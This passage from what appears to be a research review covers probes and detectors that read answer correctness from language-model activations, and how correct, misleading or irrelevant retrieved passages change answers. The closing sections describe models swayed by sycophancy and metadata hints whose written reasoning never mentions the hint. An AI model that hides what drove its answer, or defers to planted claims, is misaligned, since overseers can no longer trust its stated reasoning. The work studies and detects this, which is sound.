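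Timing may explain why this result seems to contradict Cheang and colleagues, whose probes did badly on confident errors. Their probes used activations from before the answer, whereas Cho's used activations from after an answer that the researchers had supplied. A model may process "Sydney" differently once the word is in the text, even if its earlier activations did not mark that answer as false. Cho and colleagues did not test whether the probes work on answers that the models write themselves.

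The signal also depended heavily on the dataset. Probes trained on TruthfulQA averaged only 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets and scored below chance on a fourth, HaluEval, at 0.18 to 0.47. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, but its direction was almost at right angles to the one from TruthfulQA. For instruction-tuned models, training on several datasets at once raised the average on the first three question sets to between 0.73 and 0.91.

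*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern. The researchers used 50 questions with their answers to compute a difference-of-averages direction like that of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, then chose whichever new answer lay furthest along it. On TruthfulQA, this picked the right answer 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 29% to 40% for choosing the most probable wording. In two of the three models compared, the directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA were nearly at right angles to one another. They conclude that models represent several independent kinds of correctness.

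Alternatively, each direction may pick up whatever distinguishes right answers from wrong ones in one dataset. The wrong answers in TruthfulQA are often famous myths, and models were probably trained on many texts that call them myths. A probe could detect these myths without detecting truth in general. Cho and colleagues showed that answer length predicts almost nothing and that the probe still works on reworded answers, but a probe that detects myths could also work on reworded ones. The success of joint training suggests that the datasets share a signal, but that signal could be the model's preference, because models usually prefer the right answer on ordinary questions.

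### What steering and erasing can show

Researchers can test whether a model uses what a probe reads, as Ma and Rui did with rhymes, by changing the activations. Steering adds a multiple of a direction w to the activations while the model writes:

h′ = h + αw

Cho and colleagues steered Qwen2-7B along the direction their probe had learned. On 617 held-out TruthfulQA questions, the error rate was 56% without steering. It fell to 52% when they pushed the activations towards "correct" and rose to 61% when they pushed them the other way. Steering along random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point, so the effect was not due to disturbing the activations alone. Five other models responded similarly.

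Steering can show that a direction influences the output, but not what the direction represents. Yu and colleagues built a steering vector for Gemma-3-4B from the difference between right and wrong answers. The vector favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, even when that answer was wrong. But they had built it only from questions on which the model preferred the right answer, so it could have captured preference, truth or both. Preference is a less natural explanation of Cho's result, because models tend to prefer falsehoods on TruthfulQA questions.

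Erasing a direction removes it from the activations. When Cho and colleagues did this in five models, the probe's AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51. This shows that the erased direction carried all the information about correctness that a linear probe could use. But the test measured only the probe's performance. To show that the model relies on the direction, researchers would have to erase it while the model answers questions and find that the answers get worse.

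Neither method shows how many dimensions the signal occupies, since removing a single direction can be enough to make a linear probe fail. To measure this, Cho and colleagues swapped a small part of the activations between a right and a wrong example and checked whether the predicted correctness switched. In five models, swapping one to five dimensions worked best. The signal is therefore compact, but this doesn't show whether it represents truth, preference or something else.

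### When a text favours a wrong answer

Adding a text that pushes the model firmly towards a wrong answer distinguishes between the four candidates. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and two wrong answers 0.3 and 0.2, so that C₂ is 0.38. If a misleading passage then raises one wrong answer to 0.95 and leaves 0.05 for the right one, C₂ rises to about 0.9. A probe that measures concentration would now rate the model's answer as safer than before, even though the answer has become wrong.

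If a passage in the prompt leads the model to a wrong answer, a truth signal should fall, because the coming answer is now false. Familiarity should hardly change, since the question is still about the same subject. A probe that reads the coming answer should switch to the answer in the passage. Truth and concentration are easiest to tell apart on questions where the model was undecided, because concentration should rise as the truth signal falls. If the model was already sure of the right answer and the passage makes it equally sure of a wrong one, concentration ends up where it started.

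In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to trivia questions, using activations averaged over each answer. Without retraining the probe, Tran then added a user message saying that the model was wrong and giving a false alternative. The probe's AUROC for correctness fell from 0.848 to 0.649.

The probe behaved partly like a truth signal. When the message led the model to abandon a correct answer, the probe's output fell by 0.35 on average. But when the user asked again and the model stayed wrong, the output rose by 0.32 on questions not used to train the probe. Probes trained on shuffled labels showed no comparable rise, so a general drift in the activations does not explain the rise. Tran concludes that the probe follows the answer the model keeps, whether or not it is true.

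This resembles the claim that activations after an answer reflect its probability relative to the alternatives. The probability of the wording also tended to rise when the model repeated itself, but the two increases were only weakly related across questions, so probability does not fully explain the probe's behaviour. Llama 3 8B gave similar results on new questions, but four other models did not.

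## How added context changes answers and the signals inside the model

The text Tran added was a user's objection. More often, the added text comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds a passage and places it before the question. The passage may contain the right answer, contain a wrong one, or be unrelated to the question. Liu, Jain and colleagues compared these cases on trivia questions, using six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 13 billion parameters.

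### Three versions of a passage

The questions came from TriviaQA, which supplies documents as evidence for its answers. The correct passage for each question was a document that contained a right answer and at least 60% of the names in the question. GPT-4o summarised any passage longer than 500 tokens.

GPT-4o made the misleading passage by replacing every reference to the right answer with a plausible wrong answer and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The irrelevant passage was the correct passage for a different question. It could not share any words with the right answer, and a text encoder had to rate it as dissimilar to the original question's correct passage.

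The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No passage | Correct | Misleading | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 70.8 | 88.8 | 35.8 | 57.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1 | 83.3 | 34.0 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.1 | 84.5 | 31.4 | 46.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.9 | 90.6 | 40.6 | 72.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.8 | 85.6 | 33.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 43.5 | 81.5 | 30.1 | 29.3 |

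The passages also change how accurate blind guessing is. For Llama 3 8B, blind guessing is right 88.8% of the time with correct passages but only 57.9% with irrelevant ones. A probe that was 75% accurate in all four conditions would be 17 points more accurate than blind guessing with irrelevant passages and 14 points less accurate with correct ones.

Irrelevant passages affected some models much more than others. Gemma lost about two points, while Qwen 2.5 3B lost 14 and did slightly worse than it did with misleading passages. The models were instructed in the prompt to use the passage, and unattempted questions counted as wrong, so some of these losses may be cases where the model declined to answer because the passage didn't help.

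### Wrong answers and abstentions

In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) counted abstentions separately. They tested three larger models, with up to 80 billion parameters, on 200 questions from each of four datasets. Each prompt contained a relevant document that supports the answer, a distracting one that is on topic but doesn't help, or a random one retrieved for another question. They classed a question as easy if the model could answer it without a document, and as hard otherwise.

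The table shows the results for Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA, as percentages. The base model was trained only to continue text, and the instruction-tuned version was trained further to follow instructions.

| Questions and document | Base: correct | Base: abstained | Tuned: correct | Tuned: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, relevant | 92.4 | 3.4 | 90.4 | 3.1 |
| Easy, distracting | 79.5 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 61.8 |
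| Easy, random | 89.4 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 97.6 |
| Hard, relevant | 52.5 | 11.9 | 65.2 | 7.0 |
| Hard, distracting | 14.8 | 12.8 | 0.7 | 74.2 |
| Hard, random | 15.6 | 19.0 | 0 | 98.1 |

With a random document, the base model still answered most easy questions correctly, while the tuned model almost always abstained. The other two tuned models answered 39% and 34% of the easy questions correctly. A large drop in accuracy with irrelevant text can thus come from a trained habit of abstaining rather than from lost knowledge. A probe trained to predict correctness would then partly be predicting abstention, which may be much easier.

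Yeh and Li also compared the final-layer activations at the last prompt token with and without a document. Random documents changed these activations most, and the larger the change, the more likely the model was to abstain. They conclude that models detect internally when a document is uninformative. But the final-layer activation at this position determines the first word of the reply. A reply that opens with a complaint about the document needs a different activation from one that opens with the answer, so much of the change may reflect the abstention's first word. The base model, which rarely abstained, showed almost no change.

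Earlier layers are better evidence because they do not directly set the next word. In Llama 4, prompts with random documents became distinguishable from the others at about layer 23, roughly halfway through the network. Prompts with relevant and distracting documents overlapped until much later and never separated completely. These models therefore seem to detect off-topic documents much more easily than documents that are on topic but useless.

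Relevant documents moved the final vectors only slightly, even on hard questions, but the movement was enough for a linear classifier to detect reliably whether a relevant document was present. The tuned Gemma answered 65% of hard questions correctly with a relevant document and, by definition, none without one. The distance a vector moves is therefore a poor measure of how much a document contributed. This weakens Yeh and Li's interpretation of the small movement as a sign that relevant documents often fail to influence the model when they would help most.

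Random text lowered accuracy much less when the prompt also contained a relevant document. On easy trivia questions, Gemma's accuracy was 90.4% with one relevant document alone, 87.7% with three random documents added, and 82.6% with three distracting documents added instead.

### How irrelevant text weakens an answer

Irrelevant text also changes the word probabilities of base models, so abstention cannot explain all of its effects. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) traced this change in five base models with up to 8 billion parameters in *The Intrusion Pathway*. For the prompt "The capital of Germany is", for example, they measured the score that a model gives to "Berlin" before Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

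Adding a sentence that names Berlin as the capital raised this score by 4.8, and naming Munich instead lowered it by 2.6. The sentence "Computers are useful" lowered it by 1.1, although it suggests no other city. That drop cuts the odds of "Berlin" to about a third, relative to any word whose score stays the same.

Over many factual prompts, adding a short irrelevant sentence lowered the right answer's score by 1.45 on average in Llama 3.1 8B but raised it by 0.52 in Qwen2.5 7B. Adding a paragraph of about 100 tokens lowered the score in all five models.

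The model still retrieved information about Germany when the irrelevant text was present. Kukreja and colleagues measured what the multilayer perceptrons add to the vector at the subject's token. These additions favoured words associated with the subject about as strongly with the irrelevant text as without it. The loss therefore had to arise later, as the information moved to the final position.

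They then looked for attention heads that might cause the loss. For each head h, they multiplied the attention it paid to the added text, a_h, by the fall in its direct support for the right answer, D_h:

score(h) = average of a_h × max(0, D_h without the text − D_h with the text)

The researchers call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads. The score selects heads whose support for the right answer weakens, so all of these heads show that weakening. To find its source, the researchers split each head's output, which is a sum of contributions from the tokens it attends to, into a part P from the added text and a part U from everything else. P promoted words from the added text, such as "Computers", but had almost no effect on the right answer. Support for the right answer fell because U became weaker.

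One reason is that a head's attention weights always add up to one, so attention to the added text leaves less for the question. This is probably not the whole explanation, because in three of the models the largest part of the loss came from what the heads read at the final position, where earlier layers may have changed the vector.

Kukreja and colleagues then blocked about ten intrusion heads in each model, roughly 1% of all its heads, from attending to the added text when predicting the next word. The head's attention moves to the remaining tokens, so its output becomes

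U / (1 − a_h)

A head that had put 20% of its attention on the added text now gives the remaining text 25% more weight. The researchers chose the heads once, using factual prompts, and tested them on school mathematics, biomedical questions and HotpotQA, each with irrelevant material added. Blocking these heads recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. Blocking 20 heads, including some that also attend to useful passages, recovered only 31%.

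This method requires someone to mark the irrelevant text first. When a prompt contained both useful and irrelevant text, blocking the heads from reading both kinds of text made the right answer less probable in three of the five models.

A second intervention recovered 97.6% of the accuracy lost to the irrelevant text. At every step of the answer, the researchers replaced the vector at the last position with the one from a run without that text. In all four models tested, they did this with only two layers left to run. A replacement that late should mostly reproduce the answer from the run without the irrelevant text, so the high recovery is weak evidence about where in the model the text begins to interfere.

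Kukreja and colleagues found that when irrelevant text is added, support for the right answer weakens at the last token of the prompt, where probes usually read activations, while unrelated words gain support. The information about the subject survives at an earlier token. The researchers did not train correctness probes, but a probe at the last token that becomes less confident after irrelevant text may be detecting a real weakening of the answer rather than failing.

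### Predicting correctness without a passage

Liu, Jain and colleagues trained two main kinds of classifier to predict whether an answer would be correct, but tested them only without passages. The first used the activations at the step that produces the first answer token, when the model has read only the prompt. The second used the logit lens, which turns each layer's vector into rough probabilities for the next token. From these probabilities, the researchers calculated how spread out the predictions were at each layer:

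H = −Σ p(i) log p(i)

This quantity, the entropy, is zero when all the probability is on one token and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. They also recorded the probability and rank that each layer gave to the token the model eventually produced. All the classifiers were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and can detect non-linear patterns.

The next table shows the results on TriviaQA. The majority column gives the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome on the test questions. For stated confidence, the model answered and then rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

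| Model | Majority, accuracy | Activations, accuracy | Logit lens, accuracy | Activations, AUROC | Logit lens, AUROC | Stated confidence, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.699 | 0.759 | 0.782 | 0.647 | 0.790 | 0.783 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.591 | 0.679 | 0.779 | 0.631 | 0.847 | 0.512 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.621 | 0.702 | 0.776 | 0.647 | 0.835 | 0.537 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.735 | 0.785 | 0.774 | 0.616 | 0.747 | 0.592 |
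| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.567 | 0.782 | 0.751 | 0.774 | 0.826 | 0.736 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.565 | 0.749 | 0.729 | 0.735 | 0.812 | 0.687 |

The paper highlights an accuracy of about 75% from the activations at the first answer token. The average is 74%, compared with 63% for always guessing the majority class. For Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the classifier beats that baseline by only five or six points, and the reported results are from the best layer, which slightly favours the classifier. The paper also calls stated confidence a poor predictor, but Llama 3 8B's confidence ratings predicted nearly as well as its logit-lens classifier.

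Most of the AUROCs from activations are lower than the 0.73 to 0.83 that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues obtained on trivia with a single direction. The choice of classifier may explain the difference, because a decision tree splits on one number at a time, and a weighted sum is better suited to a signal spread thinly over thousands of numbers.

Random forests may predict errors on multiple-choice questions better than linear probes do. On MMLU, forests using the logit lens had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.94, and those using activations had 0.58 to 0.74. Ashok and May's linear probes could barely predict errors on such questions, possibly because a linear score cannot identify cases where the model gives several options similar probabilities. Entropy measures this directly, so these results support that explanation. The set-ups also differed, since these models gave only a letter, whereas Llama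 in the earlier experiment first wrote an explanation.

### Measuring reliance on the passage

For questions with passages, Liu, Jain and colleagues tested whether a model's activations distinguish a correct passage from a misleading or irrelevant one, using two scores from other researchers' earlier work. They did not predict whether the model would answer these questions correctly.

The parametric knowledge score is meant to measure how much the model draws on what it learned in training. Multilayer perceptrons are thought to store much of that knowledge. At each layer, the researchers applied the logit lens just before and just after the multilayer perceptron, which gives two sets of next-token probabilities, q_before and q_after. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, a measure of difference that is zero when they are identical:

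PKS = JSD(q_before, q_after)

The external context score is meant to measure how much the answer draws on the passage. For each attention head, the researchers took the passage tokens that received the most attention and averaged their vectors to get e. They then compared e with x, the final-layer vector of an answer token, by the cosine of the angle between them:

ECS = (e · x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖)

They averaged both scores over layers and answer tokens, and combined them into a weighted difference:

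Ψ = ECS − λ · PKS

The constant λ rescales the knowledge score so that the two scores have the same average. A high Ψ suggests that the model relied more on the passage than on its memory. Ψ does not measure whether the passage is true.

For each question, the researchers calculated Ψ with the correct passage and with one of the others, and counted how often the correct passage scored higher. They did the same with the model's stated confidence and with the probability it gave to the true answer. The table shows averages over four models.

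| Measure | Correct above misleading | Correct above irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted difference Ψ | 79.2% | 84.3% |
| Confidence stated before answering | 21.4% | 78.6% |
| Confidence stated after answering | 19.9% | 65.9% |
| Probability of the true answer | 84.8% | 76.6% |

The last measure requires knowing the true answer, so an operator could not use it on a new question. It is a check that the passages had the intended effect.

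The confidence figures of about 20% look much worse than chance, which could mean that the models were more confident after misleading passages, but ties could also explain them. The ratings are whole numbers, and a correct passage and its misleading version differ in only a few words, so a model may often give both the same rating. The researchers counted only strictly higher scores as successes, so every tie was a failure. If 60% of the pairs tied and the rest split evenly, the result would be 20%.

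Liu, Jain and colleagues do not report how many pairs tied, so it is unclear whether the models preferred misleading passages or were indifferent. But ties cannot explain the whole gap between stated confidence and Ψ. Even if all the failures were ties, and each tie counted as half a success, stated confidence would score about 60%, which is still below Ψ in each of the four models.

The reason Ψ ranks correct passages higher is less clear. A model that learned Canberra as the answer in training may rely less on a passage that gives Sydney. Ψ would then measure whether the passage agrees with what the model learned, and would favour the wrong passage whenever the learned answer was wrong. GPT-4o may also have made the misleading passages slightly unnatural when it replaced the right answers. One could test the first possibility on questions the model gets wrong without a passage, and the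 second by having GPT-4o replace the right answer with another correct name for it.

An operator also usually has only one passage, rather than a correct and a misleading version to compare. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) used similar context and knowledge scores to predict whether a single answer was correct. On their main test set, the context score had an AUROC of 0.536 and the knowledge score 0.664.

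### Detectors trained on answers with passages

Liu, Tang and Tung built a stronger detector, called BEATRICE, for Qwen3.5-9B. It combines layer 17 activations with token probabilities, the amount each layer adds to the residual stream, and the pattern of attention. Small neural networks process different combinations of these signals, and a final network merges the most useful ones. The detector runs after the model answers but needs no further samples.

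The researchers trained one detector on questions alone and another on questions with the datasets' supporting passages. They trained on MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They used PopQA, Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google) and TriviaQA only for testing.

They compared the detector with methods that measure agreement among repeated answers. One of these, semantic entropy, samples ten more answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. Each cell in the table gives the figure without a passage first, then the figure with one.

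| Dataset | Model's accuracy | AUROC of BEATRICE | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 14.0% → 51.4% | 0.804 → 0.874 | 0.685 → 0.686 |
| HotpotQA | 37.8% → 93.4% | 0.844 → 0.829 | 0.839 → 0.713 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 36.4% → 89.4% | 0.792 → 0.954 | 0.755 → 0.738 |
| These three combined | 29.4% → 78.1% | 0.839 → 0.932 | 0.790 → 0.773 |
| PopQA | 22.4% → 39.3% | 0.924 → 0.948 | 0.876 → 0.751 |
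| Natural Questions | 42.7% → 32.5% | 0.814 → 0.896 | 0.758 → 0.561 |
| TriviaQA | 70.8% → 78.1% | 0.874 → 0.930 | 0.917 → 0.836 |

The rise from 0.839 to 0.932 on the combined set partly reflects the mixture of datasets. With passages, the model gets nearly half of the MuSiQue questions wrong but few of the others, so recognising a MuSiQue question helps to predict an error. Predicting errors from each dataset's error rate alone would give an AUROC of 0.63 without passages and 0.77 with them. BEATRICE still improved within five of the six datasets. The small drop on HotpotQA means little, because the model made only 33 errors there with passages.

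Classifiers that received only the question, the answer and any passage as text showed much of the same improvement. Between the two settings, the AUROC of the best of these rose from 0.831 to 0.902 on the combined set and from 0.771 to 0.833 on Natural Questions, about three-quarters of BEATRICE's rise. A classifier can check an answer against a passage without access to the activations. BEATRICE remained ahead on every test set, but these text classifiers were small. A large language model given the same text might do better, as Qwen did when it judged Llama's answers.

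Repeated sampling became less informative when the model was given passages, especially on Natural Questions. There, the passages lowered the model's accuracy by ten points, and 45% of its wrong answers appeared in them word for word. If a passage leads the model to the same wrong answer every time, the samples agree and the answer looks reliable. BEATRICE improved on these questions, so it must use more than how much the sampled answers agree.

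The two AUROCs for each dataset come from separate detectors, each trained on labels for the answers given in its own setting. They show that correctness is predictable in both settings, but not that a detector trained without passages would work on answers given with one. The three test-only datasets measure how well a detector works on new questions in the same kind of context.

### Fewer errors, lower precision

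On the combined test set, AUROC rose when passages were added, but BEATRICE's area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) fell from 0.913 to 0.826. AUPRC summarises precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are actually wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags.

Precision fell because the model made fewer errors when given passages. For example, a detector might flag 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Without passages, 706 of every 1,000 answers are wrong, so the detector flags 565 wrong answers and 29 right ones, and its precision is 95%. With passages, only 219 are wrong, so it flags 175 wrong answers and 78 right ones, and its precision is 69%.

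A random detector's AUPRC equals the error rate, which fell from 0.706 to 0.219, so BEATRICE's margin over a random detector grew from 0.21 to 0.61. On Natural Questions, where passages made errors more common, BEATRICE's AUPRC and AUROC both rose.

An operator may care about both AUROC, which measures how well the detector separates right from wrong answers, and precision, which measures the share of its alarms that are correct. When added passages make a model more accurate, a detector with a higher AUROC can still produce a larger share of false alarms.

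### Which activations the detector needs

Liu, Tang and Tung conclude that the signal lies mainly in the answer tokens. They retrained the detector after removing the signals from the answer, question or passage tokens. With passages included, removing the answer signals lowered the AUROC on the combined set from 0.932 to 0.919, while removing the question or passage signals lowered it to 0.926 or 0.927. On TriviaQA, removing the answer signals lowered the AUROC by 0.027, while removing the question or passage signals lowered it by at most 0.005.

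The answer tokens matter most, but a detector without them performs almost as well on the combined set, so most of the signal is also available at other positions. It may not have been available before the model answered, because the attention signals at the question and passage tokens include the attention those tokens later received from the answer tokens. A detector meant to predict correctness before the answer exists would have to exclude those signals too.

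To test what each kind of signal contributes, the researchers also replaced one kind with its average value and recorded when this changed the detector's verdict. Activations from layer 17 mattered most in both settings. When the verdict depended on attention, the detector was right only 57% of the time without passages, but 81% of the time with them.

Attention seems to help by showing whether the passage supports the answer, not whether it is true. When a wrong answer appeared word for word in the passage, the verdicts that depended on attention were right only 11% of the time on the combined set, and never on Natural Questions or TriviaQA. A detector that relies mainly on attention would therefore miss many of the errors that a bad passage causes.

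How the signals compare also depends on the model. When the researchers repeated the study with Gemma 4 E4B, a smaller model, attention was more informative than for Qwen. The predictive value of agreement between samples fell to chance or below on most test sets, partly because Gemma often repeated the same refusal or the same wrong short answer.

### Deciding when to search

Liu, Tang and Tung used their two detectors to control a search system. The model first answers without a passage, and the first detector estimates the probability that the answer is correct. If the estimate is at least 0.6, the system returns the answer. Otherwise it retrieves three passages from Wikipedia, has the model answer again and applies the second detector. It can repeat this for up to four rounds, with new passages each time. If no answer reaches 0.6, it returns the one with the highest score.

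One question was what gemstone the Moonstone is in Wilkie Collins's novel of that name. The model first answered "Moonstone", and the detector gave this a probability of 0.57. After a search, the model answered "Diamond". The detector gave this 0.90, and the system returned that answer.

The second detector was trained on the datasets' own passages, which are often more useful than search results. In a test on 3,000 questions with retrieved passages, Qwen answered 48% correctly, and the detector's AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90 on each dataset. On five of the six datasets, the AUROC was lower than with the original passages. The labels for this test also included answers on which the judges disagreed, so the change in passages may not explain the whole drop.

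The system gave more exactly matching answers than any alternative tested, averaged over the six datasets, while generating fewer than four answers per question. Systems that used only the first answer to decide whether to search did little better than always searching once, so scoring the answer again after the search seems to account for most of the gain. A method that generated more than 13 answers per question did better than the system on the two hardest datasets, and a single search did about as well as the system on TriviaQA.

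## Misleading context, hints and confident errors

A text that favours a wrong answer raises three questions: whether it will change the model's answer, whether the answer will be wrong, and whether the model's activations still contain the right answer. Suppose a passage gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, and a model that reads it answers "Sydney". The answer is wrong in any case, but the passage has swayed the model if it would otherwise have answered "Canberra", and not if it would have answered "Sydney" anyway. A passage can also sway a model from a wrong answer to a right one.

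The detectors in Liu, Tang and Tung's search system predict only whether an answer is correct. An operator who suspects a bad passage also needs to know whether the model relied on it, because removing a passage the model didn't use won't help.

### Questions that flip from right to wrong

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) measured how passages in the prompt change the answers and uncertainty of three open-weight models: Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Fanar 9B, which was built mainly for Arabic. The models answered 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions with no passage, with the dataset's supporting passage, and with a misleading passage written by GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers sampled 15 answers per question in each condition, and GPT-4.1 mini judged them.

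Zhou and colleagues class a question as mostly right if more than 60% of its 15 answers are correct (at least ten), and as mostly wrong if fewer than 40% are (at most five). Without a passage, the share of correct answers varied widely between questions. Correct passages pushed it towards 100% and misleading ones towards zero. The misleading passages had a stronger effect than in LLM Microscope, where models still answered about a third of trivia questions correctly.

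The prompt may explain part of the effect. Whenever it included a passage, it also included an instruction to answer only with facts from that passage, and to say "I don't know" if they were not enough. A model that repeats a false statement from the passage is following this instruction, so its answer does not show that it would have relied on the passage otherwise.

The paper also describes the misleading passages in two ways. According to the main text, GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the supporting passages, but according to the appendix, it wrote short invented texts for questions the model had consistently answered correctly. An invented text of one or two sentences contains little besides the false claim, whereas a rewritten passage may include details that conflict with it.

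Zhou and colleagues then looked at the questions that models mostly answered correctly without a passage but mostly answered incorrectly with a misleading one. With the misleading passage, measured uncertainty fell in all three models and varied less from question to question. It should have risen if the models had registered a conflict between the passage and what they had learned. The fall was largest in Gemma and modest in Fanar. In a fourth model, gpt-oss-20B, which the researchers tested only on Natural Questions, uncertainty stayed about the same.

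In one example, Qwen answered "Joe Biden" when asked who the president of the United States is, which was correct when the model was trained. When a second prompt stated that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, Qwen named Oliver Trump, and the words in this answer had higher scores than those in the first. When a third prompt told it only to think about who had won, it replied that it didn't know.

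The comparison leaves out questions on which a misleading passage made the model waver, because a question with six to nine of its 15 answers still correct counted as neither mostly right nor mostly wrong. Uncertainty is most likely to grow on these questions, so the result shows that models are confident when a passage has firmly swayed them, not that misleading passages always make them more confident.

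### What the uncertainty measure responds to

Zhou and colleagues calculate uncertainty from the model's next-token scores before Softmax, and treat a high score as strong evidence for a token. If a₁ to a_K are the K highest scores, then

EU = K / Σ (a_k + 1)

EU, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty that comes from a lack of evidence. If K = 2 and the two highest scores are 20 and 18, EU is 2 / (21 + 19), or 0.05. If a passage raises the scores to 30 and 28, EU falls to 0.033. But the gap between the scores is still 2, so the first token remains about seven times as probable as the second. EU can therefore fall without probability becoming more concentrated on one answer, because that concentration depends only on the differences between scores.

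The researchers averaged the ten lowest token values in each response. This average distinguished the conditions best, but it also depends on the length of the response. Suppose a four-token answer has a value of 0.05 at every token. If the model gives the same answer in a 15-token sentence, and the other 11 tokens have values of 0.03, the ten lowest values are all 0.03. The average falls from 0.05 to 0.03, although the model is no more certain of the answer.

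Adding a passage could well have made the responses longer, because the prompt with a passage asked the model to cite its source, while the prompt without one asked only for a concise answer. Words copied from a passage are also easy to predict. Longer responses would lower measured uncertainty with both correct and misleading passages, and Zhou and colleagues found this drop in their three main models. Response length does not easily explain why gpt-oss-20B's uncertainty fell with correct passages but not with misleading ones. Comparing uncertainty only at the tokens that name the answer would remove most of the problem.

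### Probes on confident errors

Since uncertainty failed to reveal these errors, Zhou and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on activations from different tokens of the answer, such as the last token, the tokens that state the answer, or an average over the most or least uncertain tokens. They compared the probes with three measures that do not need a probe: the average log-probability of the wording, the model's judgement of whether its answer is true, and a score that combines two kinds of uncertainty.

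The table gives the AUROC of the best of these three measures, followed by that of the best probe.

| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar 9B | 0.597 → 0.734 | 0.774 → 0.783 | 0.757 → 0.833 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.642 → 0.794 | 0.774 → 0.812 | 0.664 → 0.703 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.598 → 0.733 | 0.806 → 0.818 | 0.791 → 0.834 |

On trivia, the probes are ahead by at most 0.04, and some of that lead comes from choosing the best of several probes. On TruthfulQA, where many errors are popular misconceptions, they are ahead by about 0.14 or 0.15. Probes therefore seem to help most where a model is likely to be confident and wrong.

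However, the models answered all of these questions without a passage. Zhou and colleagues write in their abstract that the probes capture the changes that context causes, but none of their probe results involves a misleading passage. A misconception from training and a false claim in the prompt may also affect a model's activations differently. A probe that detects well-known myths, for instance, would not help with a false statement that GPT-4.1 mini has just invented.

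### Paired prompts with and without a hint

A researcher can test whether a text swayed a model by asking the same question with and without it. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models* (2025) did this with hints, using Qwen2.5-7B and MMLU questions. The study concerns cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer and then writes an explanation that never mentions the hint. Probes could predict early in the explanation whether the model would follow the hint. At the end of the explanation, they could also distinguish answers that depended on the hint from answers the model would have given anyway.

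A larger experiment in 2026 used a similar design with Qwen3-8B and models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The questions came from MMLU, the harder part of ARC, a set of common-sense questions and a set of algebra problems. Each question had four or five options, and the researchers made a separate prompt with a hint for each option.

There were three types of hint. A sycophancy hint was a statement that an expert had indicated a particular option. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with people even when they are wrong. A consistency hint started the model's reply with the option, so that the model seemed to have already chosen it. A metadata hint was a tag before the question that labelled the option as correct.

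The researchers sorted the responses into three categories. A response is swayed (they call it "motivated") if the model chooses the hinted option but chose a different one without the hint. It is already in agreement if the model chooses the hinted option both with and without the hint. It is resistant if the model does not choose the hinted option.

In one case, Qwen3-8B answered A to a science question without a hint, and B when a hint in the metadata gave B as the answer. The table's answers for the other three hints are invented.

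| Hinted option | Model's answer | Category |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | |
| A | A | Already in agreement |
| B | B | Swayed |
| C | A | Resistant |
| D | A | Resistant |

These categories don't depend on which option is correct. The hint for B causes an error if the correct answer is A, but corrects one if the correct answer is B. If the correct answer is C, the model is wrong with every hint in the table, including those it resists. Detecting swayed answers is therefore different from detecting errors, though the two will overlap when a model is usually right and most hints are wrong.

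### Recovering the hint from the activations

The probes in the 2026 experiment were not linear. They were recursive feature machines, which compare a new activation vector x with each training vector x′ and predict mainly from the labels of the most similar ones. Similarity falls with distance:

similarity(x, x′) = exp(−√((x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)) / L)

The matrix M determines how much a difference in each direction counts, and L determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. After each round of training, the method finds the directions in which small changes to a vector alter the prediction most, and updates M so that differences in those directions count for more. The researchers ran ten rounds.

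They first tested whether a probe could tell which option the hint had named, using activations from the last token of the model's reasoning. For the sycophancy and metadata hints, they used only responses whose reasoning did not contain the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". For Qwen and Gemma, the probe was more than 86% accurate on every dataset and hint type, compared with 20% or 25% for guessing. For Llama, it was less accurate but still well above chance. The probe also worked on responses where the model did not choose the hinted option, so it was not just predicting the model's answer.

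The probe's accuracy varied during the reasoning. For Qwen on MMLU with the sycophancy hint, a probe at layer 20 was 99% accurate at the start. Its accuracy dropped almost to the 25% expected from guessing around the middle, then rose to 95% near the end. The researchers suggest that the model returns to the hinted option as it approaches its answer.

The high accuracy at the start is unsurprising, because the model has just read the hint. When accuracy drops in the middle, the model can still retrieve the hint, which remains in the prompt and is available to attention at any later token. The rise near the end is more informative, because the model has to bring the hinted option back to the current position even though its written reasoning never mentions the hint. It may do so only because it is comparing the options before choosing one, which would explain why the hinted option can also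 be read from its activations when the model rejects it.

### Predicting a swayed answer before the reasoning

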